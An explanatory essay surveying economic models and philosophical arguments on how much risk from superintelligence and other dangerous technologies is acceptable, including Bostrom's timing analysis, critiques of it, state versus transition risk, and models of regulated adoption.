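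Since nobody knows the right inputs, Jones ran 10 million simulations with different values, including risks from 0 to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP, or about $310 billion a year in the United States, in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

Spending nothing is best when the risk is very small or money does little to reduce it. If the risk in the main case were 0.1% instead of 1%, the right amount to spend would be zero. This is because safety is so expensive in the model that even spending a year's entire output removes only a quarter of the danger. When safety is cheap, even smaller risks can be worth removing. A safety review that cost a few million dollars and removed a one-in-a-million risk would easily be worth it, because at $10 each, Americans alone would pay more than $3 billion.

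*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that work like Jones's assumes a superintelligence with the wrong goals would harm people. If some such systems were harmless, the risk of extinction would be lower than the risk of building a superintelligence with the wrong goals.

### A much stricter limit

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a question close to Jones's but get a far more cautious answer. In their main case, AI raises growth to 30% a year, and the planner has a risk aversion of 1.5 and discounts the future by 3% a year. The planner should build the AI only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28%. With log utility, the limit is 45%.

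They also find that the planner would accept certain extinction only if it came at least 196 years from now. The two results are equivalent because, at a 3% discount rate, losing everything after 196 years counts for only 0.28% as much as losing everything today. A reader who finds it monstrous to trade away everyone born after 2222 has a reason to reject the discount rate and to be careful about using the 0.28% figure.

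Most of the gap between this limit and Jones's comes from using different values for a year of life. Growiec and Prettner's formula assumes that life is worth nothing to a person at bare subsistence, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times the subsistence amount. This makes a year of life worth about 430 years of consumption. Jones's figure, based on American safety policy, is six. Using six in Growiec and Prettner's formula raises the acceptable risk from 0.28% to about 16%.

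So their limit is much too strict if each life lost in an extinction is valued at what people pay to protect their own. But they argue that the two may not be comparable, because a person who takes a deadly risk can leave children behind, whereas nobody survives an extinction. People may therefore reasonably fear extinction more than an equal chance of only their own death. They also worry that the decision will fall to a few politicians and company heads who are unusually willing to take risks.

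Even with log utility, the planner in their model would give up 87.5% of consumption every year, forever, to remove a 10% chance of immediate extinction. That exact figure is hard to take seriously as a budget. Both papers still conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety, but they disagree about how much risk is acceptable.

### Bostrom's surgery

Nick Bostrom, who is known partly for warning about human extinction, argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that people alive today might be better off launching superintelligence even at a high risk of dying from it. He compares building it to heart surgery, whereas critics of AI often compare it to Russian roulette. The surgery patient may die during the operation but will die of the disease without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom thinks a superintelligence that shared human goals could cure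 diseases and reverse aging.

The paper takes what philosophers call a person-affecting view, which here means counting only the interests of people who already exist. They have about 40 years left on average. If medicine could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% of people would die each year, and life expectancy would be around 1,400 years. Let x be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

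(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any x below 97%. If superintelligence raised the remaining years from 40 to only 60, the condition would be (1 − x) × 60 > 40, and the limit would fall to 33%. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would rise again to 67%.

But waiting is usually an option too. It gives researchers time to make the system safer, while people go on dying of other causes. Bostrom assumes that safety work removes a fixed share of the remaining risk each year. The table gives the waits that maximize life expectancy, calculated from the paper's formula.

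| Risk if launched today | 1% of risk removed a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | No wait | No wait | 0.6 years | 0.7 years |
| 20% | No wait | 0.7 years | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | No wait | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |

The best wait before launch is short when safety work progresses very fast, because launching soon becomes safe enough. It can also be short when progress is very slow, because waiting does little to reduce the risk. For example, if launching now has a 50% chance of killing everyone and safety work progresses at 1% a year, the best choice is to launch immediately.

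If further work cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to 18.6%, however high it was to begin with. Another year of work would then reduce the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die during that year, and about 81% of them would otherwise have lived to enjoy a successful launch, so about 2% of people would miss out because of the delay. With any longer wait, the loss from these deaths would exceed the gain from lower risk.

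These results depend mostly on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years of life, the best wait at a 20% risk and 10% progress would be almost 11 years instead of about eight months. Bostrom also finds that discounting future years of life by 3% a year lengthens the wait at a 50% risk from 9.4 years to 11.3. A better quality of life after the launch shortens waits, and a preference for a safe short life over a risky long one lengthens them. If ordinary medicine found a way to slow aging, people could reasonably wait much longer.

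Bostrom thinks the best time to pause is after AGI exists but before it is widely used. Researchers could then study the actual system, and perhaps use it to help with the safety work, so a month of work would improve safety more than it does now. He advises moving quickly toward AGI and then pausing briefly, usually for months or a few years. Testing improves the plan because developers can launch early if the system keeps passing and hold back if it fails.

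All of this assumes that safety work progresses at a known rate, an assumption that *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) drops. In its model, safety knowledge comes from the same computing power that companies use to build more capable AI, and nobody knows in advance how much safety a given amount of computing power will produce. A pause is then worth less if the computing power is used for other things, and a fixed end date is harder to defend.

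Bostrom says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, partly because a badly run pause could do more harm than good. The analysis also leaves out future generations, the moral status of digital minds, and who would share in the benefits.

### Future generations

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström counts Bostrom among the thinkers who most influenced his views on AI, but says the paper shocked him. Bostrom's earlier work had stressed the enormous number of people who might live in the future. Häggström objects that this paper leaves them out, and that its stated restriction to existing people is a "deniability clause". If anyone calls the conclusion reckless, Bostrom can answer that he was only working out what one moral view implies. But policymakers may act on the paper long before he publishes the other half of the analysis.

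Bostrom has replied to critics that he does not think the person-affecting view is correct on its own, though it may be part of a better one. He adds that his earlier papers, which counted all possible future people, were even further from how governments make decisions. That is probably true, since governments rarely budget for the distant future, but they don't treat their country's survival beyond the present generation as worthless.

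Leaving out future people greatly raises the acceptable risk. About 130 million people are born each year. Suppose humanity would continue for 10,000 years at that rate, with each person living 73 years, and that a successful launch would lengthen only the lives of people alive today. Counting everyone lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to about 10%. If humanity would last a million years, the acceptable risk falls to about 0.1%.

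Supporters of early launch can argue, as Jones's model suggests, that future people would also live longer. This is a much better reason not to give up superintelligence forever than it is to hurry. The people who would die during a century of waiting are a small share of everyone who might live over the next million years, while cutting the risk of extinction by even one percentage point protects 1% of them. Bostrom himself argued in 2003 that, if everyone counts, very long delays can be worthwhile if they make extinction less likely. The case for launching within a few years therefore depends almost entirely on giving extra weight to people alive now.

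Many people alive now care about what happens after they die. Bostrom considers grandparents who would accept a delay for the sake of their grandchildren, but he thinks this roughly cancels out, because the young also want their parents and grandparents to live. The two wishes cancel out only among relatives who already exist. Someone who wants there to be people in the year 3000 also has a reason to accept a delay, and no similar wish for an earlier launch to offset it.

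### Who gains, and who agrees to the risk?

Bostrom expects the old, the sick and the poor to want an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. A policy that gives extra weight to the worst off would therefore move faster. The view that a person has had a full life by about 70 might be an exception, since it would give more weight to the young and favor delay. Bostrom rejects this view, citing a study of hospital patients over 80 who evidently still valued their time. Most would give up at most a month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

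This argument for speed depends on the poor getting the treatments. If only one person in a hundred received the 1,400 years and the rest kept their 40, average life expectancy after a successful launch would be about 54 years, and the acceptable risk would drop from 97% to 25%. But for the 99 people without treatment, no risk would be worth taking, because they would gain nothing and could lose their 40 years. Bostrom notes that some countries and developers might benefit more than others, but sets the matter aside.

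Adding up years of life can also justify killing people. Bostrom writes in a footnote that x could stand for the share of humanity that dies, instead of the chance that everyone does. A launch certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each would then leave people with an average of 42 years left to live, two more than today. Hardly anyone would call that an improvement. The calculation gives the change in average lifespan, but a decision that affects everyone also has to be fair to those who lose.

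Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom's paper never mentions asking people for their consent. He thinks most people would find it absurd to accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for a chance to live to 1,000. He may be wrong, since people accept risky operations when they are ill. But the study of patients over 80 that Bostrom cites measures how people value their own remaining time, not whether they would risk everyone else's. Häggström grants that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, so he asks for the consent of a solid majority of the world's population.

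The surgery analogy is weakest on individual choice. Each heart patient can decide whether to have an operation, but nobody could opt out of the launch of a superintelligence. A majority vote would not fully solve this, because the minority would still face the danger. A vote to wait would also bind everyone, including a dying patient who would gladly have taken the risk.

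## Is it safer to stop developing new technology?

Bostrom measures the harm of waiting by the number of people who die of old age and disease. Waiting can also add to the risk of catastrophe, because some dangerous technologies already exist. If every laboratory closed, nuclear arsenals and published methods for altering viruses would remain.

### The safe stasis fallacy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argues in *The Risks of Stagnation* (For Our Posterity) that a world that stopped growing would stay at today's level of risk until a nuclear war or an environmental disaster ended it. Some writers call the opposite belief, that standing still is safe, the "safe stasis fallacy". The term is used on forums for effective altruism, AI safety and the study of progress, where the essay *Safe Stasis Fallacy* credits the idea to the writer Lewis Anslow. The essay's main example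 is the campaign against nuclear power. The campaigners didn't favor coal, but delaying nuclear plants meant burning more of it because demand for electricity kept growing.

This problem differs slightly from Aschenbrenner's, which is about the dangers that remain when all development stops. The nuclear campaigners stopped one technology while everything else carried on, and people switched to a dirtier substitute. The essay also concedes that stasis is not always more dangerous than progress, and that people who accept its argument can still disagree about whether to speed up, slow down or stop.

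### The area under the hazard curve

Trammell and Aschenbrenner compare these choices by plotting the hazard rate against time. The area under the curve is the cumulative risk, X, and the chance that civilization survives is e^(−X). They first assume that all risk is state risk, so the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology. If the development of all technologies speeds up equally, the world passes through the same levels in the same order but spends less time at each, so the cumulative risk falls.

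Suppose civilization has to pass through three stages before it is safe. At the present speed each stage lasts a century, and the yearly hazards are 0.1%, 0.3% and 0.05%. The area under the hazard curve is 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.05 = 0.45, which gives a 36% chance of catastrophe. At double speed each stage lasts fifty years, so the area halves and the chance of catastrophe falls to 20%.

People living through the faster history might well think it was more dangerous. After a hundred years they would already have been through the worst stage, with an 18% chance of catastrophe, while the risk in the slower world would have been under 10%.

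If the hazard never falls far enough, the area under its curve is infinite at either speed and catastrophe is certain. So in this simple model, a uniform acceleration either lowers the cumulative risk or leaves it unchanged.

A society that stopped for good in the first stage would be safer for a while. At 0.1% a year, it would take 225 years to accumulate as much risk as the whole double-speed path. In *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth*, a forum discussion, one participant objects that stopping may be better if today's risk is low and the peak ahead is very high. If the risk in the middle stage were 3% a year, the society that stopped would stay safer for almost 1,600 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner rank paths by the chance of surviving indefinitely, and by that standard a permanent halt still comes last. But someone who cares mainly about the next few centuries could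 reasonably prefer it.

Returning to an earlier level of technology would not help either, unless people stayed there. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The risk of catastrophe may have been much lower then, but humanity would have to live through the nuclear standoffs again, and if this happened enough times, one of them would presumably end in catastrophe.

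### How growth could buy safety

Trammell and Aschenbrenner expect the hazard to fall because people will pay more for safety as they get richer.

Let A be the level of technology, which sets how much a society could consume, and let x be the share it does consume. People give up the rest for safety, by banning risky products or paying for services such as pandemic detection. In the simulation, the hazard is proportional to A × x². If technology doubles and x stays the same, the hazard doubles. But if people keep consumption at its old level and put all the new capacity into safety, x halves, x² falls to a quarter, and the hazard halves.

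A planner who weighs consumption against survival gives up no consumption for safety at first, because people are poor and need the money, so the risk of catastrophe rises with technology. As people get richer, an extra dollar matters less and they have a better future to lose, so the planner gives up some consumption and the risk falls. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some expect pollution to follow one as countries get rich.

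The hazard falls fast enough to leave a chance of avoiding catastrophe only if risk aversion, which also strongly affected the results of Jones's models, is above 1. At exactly 1, the hazard eventually falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the time elapsed. The sum of 1/t over all future years grows without limit, so catastrophe is certain.

The simulation uses a risk aversion of 1.5 and starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. In it, the hazard is about 0.1% a year today and peaks around 2050, and civilization has about a 65% chance of surviving from now on. Only about 3 percentage points of the 35% risk come before the peak. Most of the rest comes during the decline, because in the long run the hazard halves only about every 170 years. A sudden ten-year leap in technology today would raise the chance of survival by about 0.7 percentage points.

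Technology can keep growing forever and still grow too slowly for civilization to last indefinitely. With the simulation's figures, civilization has no chance of doing so if technology grows only as fast as the fifth power of time, because the hazard then falls no faster than 1/t. Steady percentage growth, even at a low rate, eventually outpaces any power of time.

Rich countries have shown some signs of spending more on safety. Clancy (2024), in *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks*, points to the growing share of research and spending that goes to health, and to the sharp rise since 1970 in the cost of complying with safety and environmental rules. But most of that protects people from ordinary dangers. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, about a millionth of its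 output. They think this greatly understates what the world gives up to reduce that risk, because it omits work against smaller disasters that also makes large ones less likely, and the consumption people forgo when governments ban something.

### When speed adds to the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner also give a counterexample to the claim that faster is safer. Suppose protection improves on a fixed schedule, whatever happens in the laboratories. Let t be time in centuries, and let the hazard per century be

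0.1 × (1 + t)^k × (1 + t)^(−2).

The first of the two powers of (1 + t) stands for dangerous technology, which grows faster when k is larger. The second stands for people's exposure to it, which shrinks as protection improves. The 0.1 sets the starting hazard at 10% a century, or roughly 0.1% a year. The table compares slow growth in technology (k = 0.5) with fast growth (k = 1.5).

| Time elapsed | Chance of having survived, slow technology | Chance of having survived, fast technology |
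|---|---|---|
| 300 years | 90% | 82% |
| 9,900 years | 84% | 17% |
| About a million years | 82% | Under 1 in 100 million |
| Forever | 82% | 0 |

If technology develops slowly, the total area under the hazard curve is 0.2, which leaves a good chance of lasting forever. If it develops quickly, the hazard still falls every year, so people might believe they were getting safer, but it falls so slowly that the area grows without limit and there is no chance of lasting forever.

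The answer depends on whether safety comes from technology or from the passage of time. If the same research produces vaccines and dangerous viruses, speeding it up brings both sooner. But treaties and competent inspectorates may take decades to build however fast the research goes, so faster research could bring the dangers before these protections are ready. Clancy describes a similar case, in which a philanthropist's grants speed up academic science and bring forward the discovery that lets terrorists build new viruses. The grants don't speed up the defense, which AI companies develop on their own schedule. The weapon therefore arrives before the defense instead of after it, and many people die who would otherwise have lived.

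Transition risk makes it harder to judge whether faster development is safer. If each new experiment carries its own fixed risk, going faster doesn't change the total risk, but never running the later experiments would avoid their risk. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, going faster lowers the total risk if doubling the pace of development less than doubles the yearly risk, and raises it if the yearly risk more than doubles. For example, doubling the pace might quadruple the yearly risk if overstretched inspectors missed more mistakes.

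Suppose that doubling the pace of technological development halves the state risks still ahead and doubles the transition risks. If at today's pace the state risks add up to 0.20 and the transition risks to 0.05, doubling the pace lowers the total from 0.25 to 0.20. Quadrupling it brings the total back to 0.25, because the state risks fall to 0.05 but the transition risks rise to 0.20. If the two starting figures were swapped, the safest pace would be half of today's.

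In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), the December 2025 version concludes that the safest growth rate may be finite but stays above zero "as long as there is any state risk at all". The abstract of that version adds that this rate "may easily be high". Below it, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. But the safest rate could still be lower than today's, and nobody has measured whether it is.

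People can also respond to transition risk. A planner who sees several dangerous experiments running at once will spend more on safety, which helps most when one measure covers them all. Testing sewage for new germs protects against accidents at ten laboratories for the same cost as at one, but protective suits cost just as much per laboratory when all ten work at the same time. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula exaggerates this saving.

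### Will the danger pass?

The astronomer Carl Sagan called the present a "time of perils", in which humanity has gained the power to destroy itself but not yet the wisdom to avoid it. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad objects that people mostly assume this period will end. They attribute the high risk to the destructiveness of new technologies, but future technologies will probably be far more powerful, so the same reasoning suggests that the risk will keep rising.

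Humanity's chance of survival depends heavily on how long the dangerous period lasts. At a risk of 20% a century, humanity has a 64% chance of getting through two centuries, but only about 1 chance in 70,000 of getting through fifty. Thorstad doubts that humanity will become wise enough to end the danger quickly. If all nations acted as one, for example, they would count the whole world's losses instead of only their own. But several countries each hold at least 5% of the world's population, so acting as one would make preventing extinction at most 20 times as important to them. He thinks the danger would have to fall by much more than that.

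Thorstad considers the Kuznets curve one of the best arguments that the danger will pass, but he has several doubts about the version Aschenbrenner published in 2020. In that model, the risk comes from how much people consume, whereas most people who fear extinction fear particular technologies, such as engineered germs. Safety technology can also be dangerous. A system that could push an asteroid away from Earth could also push one toward it, and Thorstad notes that some of the people most worried about extinction oppose developing such a system for that reason.

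His last doubt is about politics. Each country bears the full burden of its own precautions but gets only part of the benefit, so countries tend to take too few. In *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a forum discussion of the 2020 paper, Carl Shulman similarly objected that Aschenbrenner treated safety policy as a single choice by all of humanity, which leaves out competition between countries.

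Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that Thorstad was criticizing an earlier draft and that they believe the new model withstands the objection. His first doubt no longer applies, because the hazard now rises directly with technology. His second is harder to dismiss, because the new model still assumes that a society can always lower the hazard by holding consumption constant and spending the gains from new technology on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue that if this assumption were false, catastrophe would be unavoidable at any speed, so speeding up could not make survival less likely.

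That defense works only for someone who cares only about the chance of lasting forever. Even if catastrophe is certain, people have reason to care when it happens. A world that stopped developing technology when the risk of catastrophe was 0.01% a year would last 10,000 years on average, while one that continued until the risk reached 1% a year would last about a hundred. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilization's life expectancy in this way.

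They also concede that if governments do much less than they should, acceleration may lower risk by less than the model predicts, or even raise it. That would take a policy failure they describe as "severe and lasting". They cite work in which Shulman and a colleague argue that today's policy is far from the best one, but nobody knows whether this failure will last.

Thorstad leaves aside the possibility that AI could end the danger. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to his work, argues that superintelligence is a single trial, not a risk that humanity runs again every century. It may be impossible to build, but if someone builds it, humanity either survives the transition or does not. A benign superintelligence might also suppress other dangers. The hazard could therefore become low, but this would depend on the outcome of one transition, and the argument for speed is weakest on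 transition risk.

### Faster science and engineered pandemics

Matt Clancy, who wrote his report as a research fellow at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, asks whether a philanthropist should pay to speed up science as a whole, a more practical question than whether civilization lasts forever. The money could, for example, fund tests of better ways to award grants, or repeats of important experiments. If the answer is no, the philanthropist can spend the money on something else, and Clancy does not propose slowing science down.

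On the benefit side, science raises incomes and improves health. In his preferred model, an average dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone earning $50,000 a year.

To estimate the harm from faster science, Clancy assumes that at some point soon, scientific progress will make it much easier to design deadly viruses, and that the yearly risk of a biological catastrophe will then jump. Faster science brings that date forward. He takes the size of the jump from the 2022 forecasting tournament. Its superforecasters thought an engineered pathogen was half as likely as a natural one to cause a pandemic that killed over 1% of humanity before 2031, but slightly more likely to cause one by 2100.

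In Clancy's model, if engineered pandemics could never end civilization, science would be worth speeding up as long as the pandemics added less than about 0.15 percentage points to the annual death rate. With 8 billion people, that is 12 million extra deaths a year, or about a fifth of the number who now die from all causes. Clancy finds that the tournament's forecasts imply far fewer deaths, even when he uses the experts' figures, which are about 20 times those of the superforecasters.

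The risk of extinction can reverse that result. The experts' forecasts imply a yearly extinction risk about 140 times as high as the superforecasters' do. In one version of the model, someone who accepts the experts' figure should oppose faster science if the future is worth more than 100 years of humanity's present well-being. A risk 140 times smaller would raise that threshold to at least 14,000 years.

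Someone who counts only the next few generations would therefore speed up science if the superforecasters are right, but might hesitate if the experts are right. Someone who expects humanity to flourish for a million years, and counts everyone who would live in that time, might hesitate in either case. Clancy leans toward the superforecasters' view.

He also considers the possibility that science will eventually make engineered pandemics easier to stop. Faster science would then start the dangerous period earlier but might also end it sooner. This raises again the question on which Thorstad disagrees with Trammell and Aschenbrenner.

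### General opposition and narrow limits

The state-risk argument is a serious problem for anyone who wants to stop all technological progress for safety. Existing dangers would remain, and a society that had stopped getting richer and inventing things would have fewer ways to reduce them. It could still disarm, since dismantling warheads depends more on treaties than on new technology. That option has little role in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's models, where people buy more safety mainly as they grow richer.

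Opponents of technology usually also want to undo some existing technology. Glendinning's list of things to dismantle begins with nuclear technology. But somebody would have to indefinitely prevent everyone else from rebuilding it, because the knowledge would survive in books and memories. Zerzan's world without farming could feed only a small fraction of the people now alive, so reaching it would itself be a global catastrophe.

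Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result concerns speeding up or slowing down all technology at once, not limiting a single technology. They say that encouraging vaccines while discouraging research that makes pathogens easier to engineer may well do more good than changing the overall pace. They write that their paper does not argue against regulating risky technologies, because growth lowers risk in their model largely by bringing strict regulation sooner. They also say it does not support Andreessen's manifesto, which they describe as a reaction to calls for heavy AI regulation.

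Some readers have drawn the broader conclusion anyway. 2PM, a business publication, tells executives that a pause "merely increases exposure time" when danger already exists. *AI acceleration*, in Faster, Please!, uses the paper to suggest that slowing AI may be the biggest risk, and argues that if making AI safe takes ten steps, taking them in five years instead of twenty means less exposure. That argument holds for danger from systems already in use. But if the steps themselves are dangerous, taking them faster does not reduce that danger, and may leave too little time to learn from each step before the next.

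In a 1955 essay that Clancy quotes, the mathematician John von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that the harmful ones could be stopped only by ending all technological progress. If he was right, a narrow limit on one technology would either fail or grow into a general halt, with all its dangers. Clancy replies that separating useful from harmful techniques for even a few years could be valuable now, if AI is about to change the world.

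A limit on one technology can still prolong other risks if that technology would have reduced them. Suppose a new AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction when developers launch it, but would otherwise remove a background hazard of 0.1% a year. Waiting ten years adds about one percentage point of background risk, so the delay makes humanity safer only if the work done in that time lowers the 5% by more than about one point. The gain is far larger in the main scenario of *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. There, humanity has a 75% chance of losing control of AI if developers proceed at full speed, and an 8% chance if they put safety research first, with a delay of no more than a year. The 75% is a forecasting group's judgment, though, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces such a risk.

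The calculation is simpler for mirror life. Nobody has made a mirror microbe, so mirror life poses no state risk that faster development could end, and nobody expects a mirror microbe to prevent a nuclear war. Waiting means giving up whatever medical or scientific benefits the microbes would have brought, but it does not prolong humanity's exposure to an older danger.

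## Why regulate development instead of banning it or leaving it free?

When a technology has much greater potential benefits than mirror life, the case for regulated development depends on three premises: the developers would not suffer all the harm from a catastrophe, some of that harm would be irreversible, and people can learn how dangerous the technology is while developing it slowly.

### What each premise rules out

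The first premise rules out leaving development free. Suppose a company worth $50 billion plans an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone, a risk that the world's people would together pay up to $80 billion to avoid. The company can lose at most what it owns, so the risk costs it $50,000 on average, plus about $10 for each manager's life. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article, describes a milder form of this imbalance in most innovation, where the benefits tend to come soon and go to particular people, while the harms come late and fall on everyone.

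Given the second premise, a government can't rely on fixing the damage afterward. If all harm were reversible, it could let companies proceed, watch for trouble, and make them stop and pay. But stopping a company doesn't remove an organism that has already spread around the world, and no one can sue after a disaster that destroys the courts.

The third premise, that people can learn more about a technology's risks, rules out a permanent ban. Research might show that a technology that looks too dangerous today is safe, in which case a permanent ban could give up its benefits needlessly. If nobody could ever learn more, the technology would look just as dangerous in fifty years, and a permanent ban would be the right choice. This premise is the hardest to establish, because for some technologies the only decisive test may be the catastrophe itself.

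### A two-year example

Suppose a new technology would bring $10 billion of benefits a year, but has a 10% chance of being harmful, in which case it would also do $80 billion of damage a year. The expected net benefit is 10 − 0.1 × 80, or $2 billion a year. Anyone who adopts the technology cannot later give it up. If it is harmful, a year of laboratory tests has an 80% chance of revealing the harm.

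Adopting the technology now is worth $4 billion over the two years. Waiting gives up the first year's benefit. There is then an 8% chance that the tests reveal harm and nobody adopts the technology, a 2% chance that they miss the harm, and a 90% chance that there is no harm. Waiting is therefore worth 0.92 × 10 − 0.02 × 80, or $7.6 billion, so it is better to wait.

Dropping any of the three premises changes the answer:

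- If the company bears only a quarter of the damage, adopting now is worth $16 billion to it and waiting $8.8 billion, so it won't wait unless someone makes it.
- If people could abandon the technology once it proved harmful, adopting now would be worth $2 billion in the first year and $7.6 billion in the second, so there would be no reason to wait.
- If the tests could reveal nothing, waiting would only waste a year. And if the chance of harm were 14% instead of 10%, adoption would lose $1.2 billion a year on average, so a ban would be best. With the tests, waiting would still be worth $6.6 billion.

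Waiting becomes even more attractive if the technology improves quickly. Suppose it is three times as productive in the second year and, if harmful, three times as damaging. Adopting now is worth $8 billion ($2 billion in the first year and $6 billion in the second), and waiting is worth $22.8 billion. Waiting is worth more because it gives up only the less productive first year and avoids second-year harm that would be three times as large.

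### Acemoglu and Lensman's model

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023), Acemoglu and Lensman apply this reasoning to a whole economy. In their model, every industry starts with an old technology whose productivity grows 2% a year, and can switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology has a 20% chance of eventually causing a disaster, which would arrive after 20 years on average. After a disaster, an industry using the new technology suffers damage of one to five times its output, and has a 50% chance of being unable to switch back.

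Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. If one were coming, there would be a 37% chance that it would not strike within 20 years. After 20 years without a disaster, the 20% probability that one is coming therefore falls to 0.2 × 0.37 / (0.2 × 0.37 + 0.8), or about 8%.

A planner who cares about everyone should let an industry adopt the technology when

gain this year > μ × λ × η × (loss if trapped).

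Industries with little potential for damage should adopt the new technology first. The table, calculated from the model's formula, shows the share of industries that should be using it. μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ (5%) is its yearly rate of arrival if it is coming, and η is the chance of being unable to switch back.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is coming | Share adopting, 2.6% growth | Share adopting, 3.8% growth |
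|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption speeds up because the damage a planner can tolerate is roughly proportional to 1/μ, where μ is the chance of a disaster. A fall in μ from 4% to 2% roughly doubles the tolerable damage, so the planner can let many more additional industries adopt the technology than after a fall from 20% to 18%.

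The faster-growing technology gets a slightly earlier start because its yearly gains build up sooner, but after about 22 years its best path falls behind that of the slower-growing one. Its damage grows along with its productivity, while a delay loses only the gains from the years of delay. With future years discounted at 4%, damage that grows 2.6% a year forever has a present value of about 71 times its first-year amount, compared with 500 times for damage that grows 3.8% a year.

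The figure of 500 is so large because 3.8% is almost equal to the discount rate. At 4%, the figure would be infinite. The result also depends on the assumption that a more productive technology does proportionally more damage, which is plausible for a tool that criminals can misuse but less so for a power plant that becomes cheaper to run. Acemoglu and Lensman admit that nobody knows the right values for their inputs, so the direction of the result is more believable than the number of decades.

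Firms left to themselves adopt the technology too soon. In one illustration from Acemoglu and Lensman's paper, firms in the most dangerous industry bear a little under half of the damage they might cause. At 2.6% growth, every industry then adopts within about 30 years instead of 43. Firms may also adopt in the wrong order, since the most harmful use can be among the most profitable. The paper's example is a social media platform that makes money from AI-generated disinformation. Taxing each industry's use could correct this, and keeping the technology out of the riskiest industries for a time could correct it in part.

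### When people learn only by using a technology

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn about the danger just by waiting, however little they use the technology. The example above follows the two-period version of their model in Gans (2024), *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*. Gans also asks what happens if people can discover harms only by using the technology. Researchers can test a drug in a laboratory, but laboratory tests may not show how students will respond to a chatbot that writes essays, or what a social media algorithm will do to a whole society.

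Suppose the chance of discovering harm in the first year, if the technology is harmful, equals the share of the market that adopts it. If adoption is reversible, full adoption can make sense even at a 20% chance of harm. The first year loses $6 billion on average, but it shows for certain whether the technology is harmful, so the second year has an 80% chance of earning $10 billion. The expected total is $2 billion, compared with nothing under a ban.

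If adoption is irreversible, it should start out partial. At a 10% chance of harm, about 64% of the market should adopt the technology in the first year. At 14%, about 44% should still adopt it, even though nobody should if there were nothing to learn.

The next table gives Gans's general results on how the chance to learn changes the best amount of early adoption, compared with having no chance to learn.

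| How people discover harm | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By waiting and testing | No change | Less if the technology looks worthwhile, otherwise no change |
| By using it | More | Less if the technology looks worthwhile, otherwise more or no change |

The case for delay is therefore strongest when the harm is irreversible and people can study it without using the technology. Before the Trinity test, some physicists feared that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere. That harm would have been irreversible, and physicists could study nitrogen fusion in an accelerator without setting off a bomb.

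Learning by use is a good argument for releasing a technology whose harms would be frequent and survivable, like the lost jobs, misinformation and cyberattacks that mostly concern Gans. A trial in a tenth of the market reveals much less about a catastrophe that would kill everyone, because the first clear sign of it might be the catastrophe itself. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (Gans 2024) finds that making companies pay for harm afterward often works better than restricting them beforehand, but a company can't pay for harm that exceeds its means.

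### A speed limit

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines learning by use with learning by waiting. In the model, a company decides how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back down. The company may know more about the danger than the regulator. It also has more reason than society to go ahead, because it ignores some of the harm to others or because it would take an outsized share of the gains.

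The best rule in this model is a limit on how far the company can scale up in each period. The regulator sets the limit at the pace it would choose if it ran the company itself with only the information it has, and revises it as evidence comes in from use or the passage of time. The company is free to go slower. The regulator doesn't need to know what the company knows, because the company is more eager to proceed than society is, so any news bad enough to make the company hold back is also a good reason for society to hold back.

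Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule guarantees a better worst-case result than this one, and that of the rules that match its guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon later. They acknowledge that their proof doesn't establish where the ceiling should be, who should set it or how to enforce it.

They also think a 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and people have learned a great deal from building them. The lack of significant harm so far is reassuring about harms that would have shown up by now, but it is weaker evidence about a rare catastrophe, which could happen without any such harm beforehand.

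### Building the defense first

Slower scaling also gives people time to make a technology less dangerous. Nick Bostrom went further in a 2002 paper that, according to Nielsen (2024), introduced the term *differential technological development*, which means speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes that governments and research funders use this idea to decide what to pay for and what to restrict.

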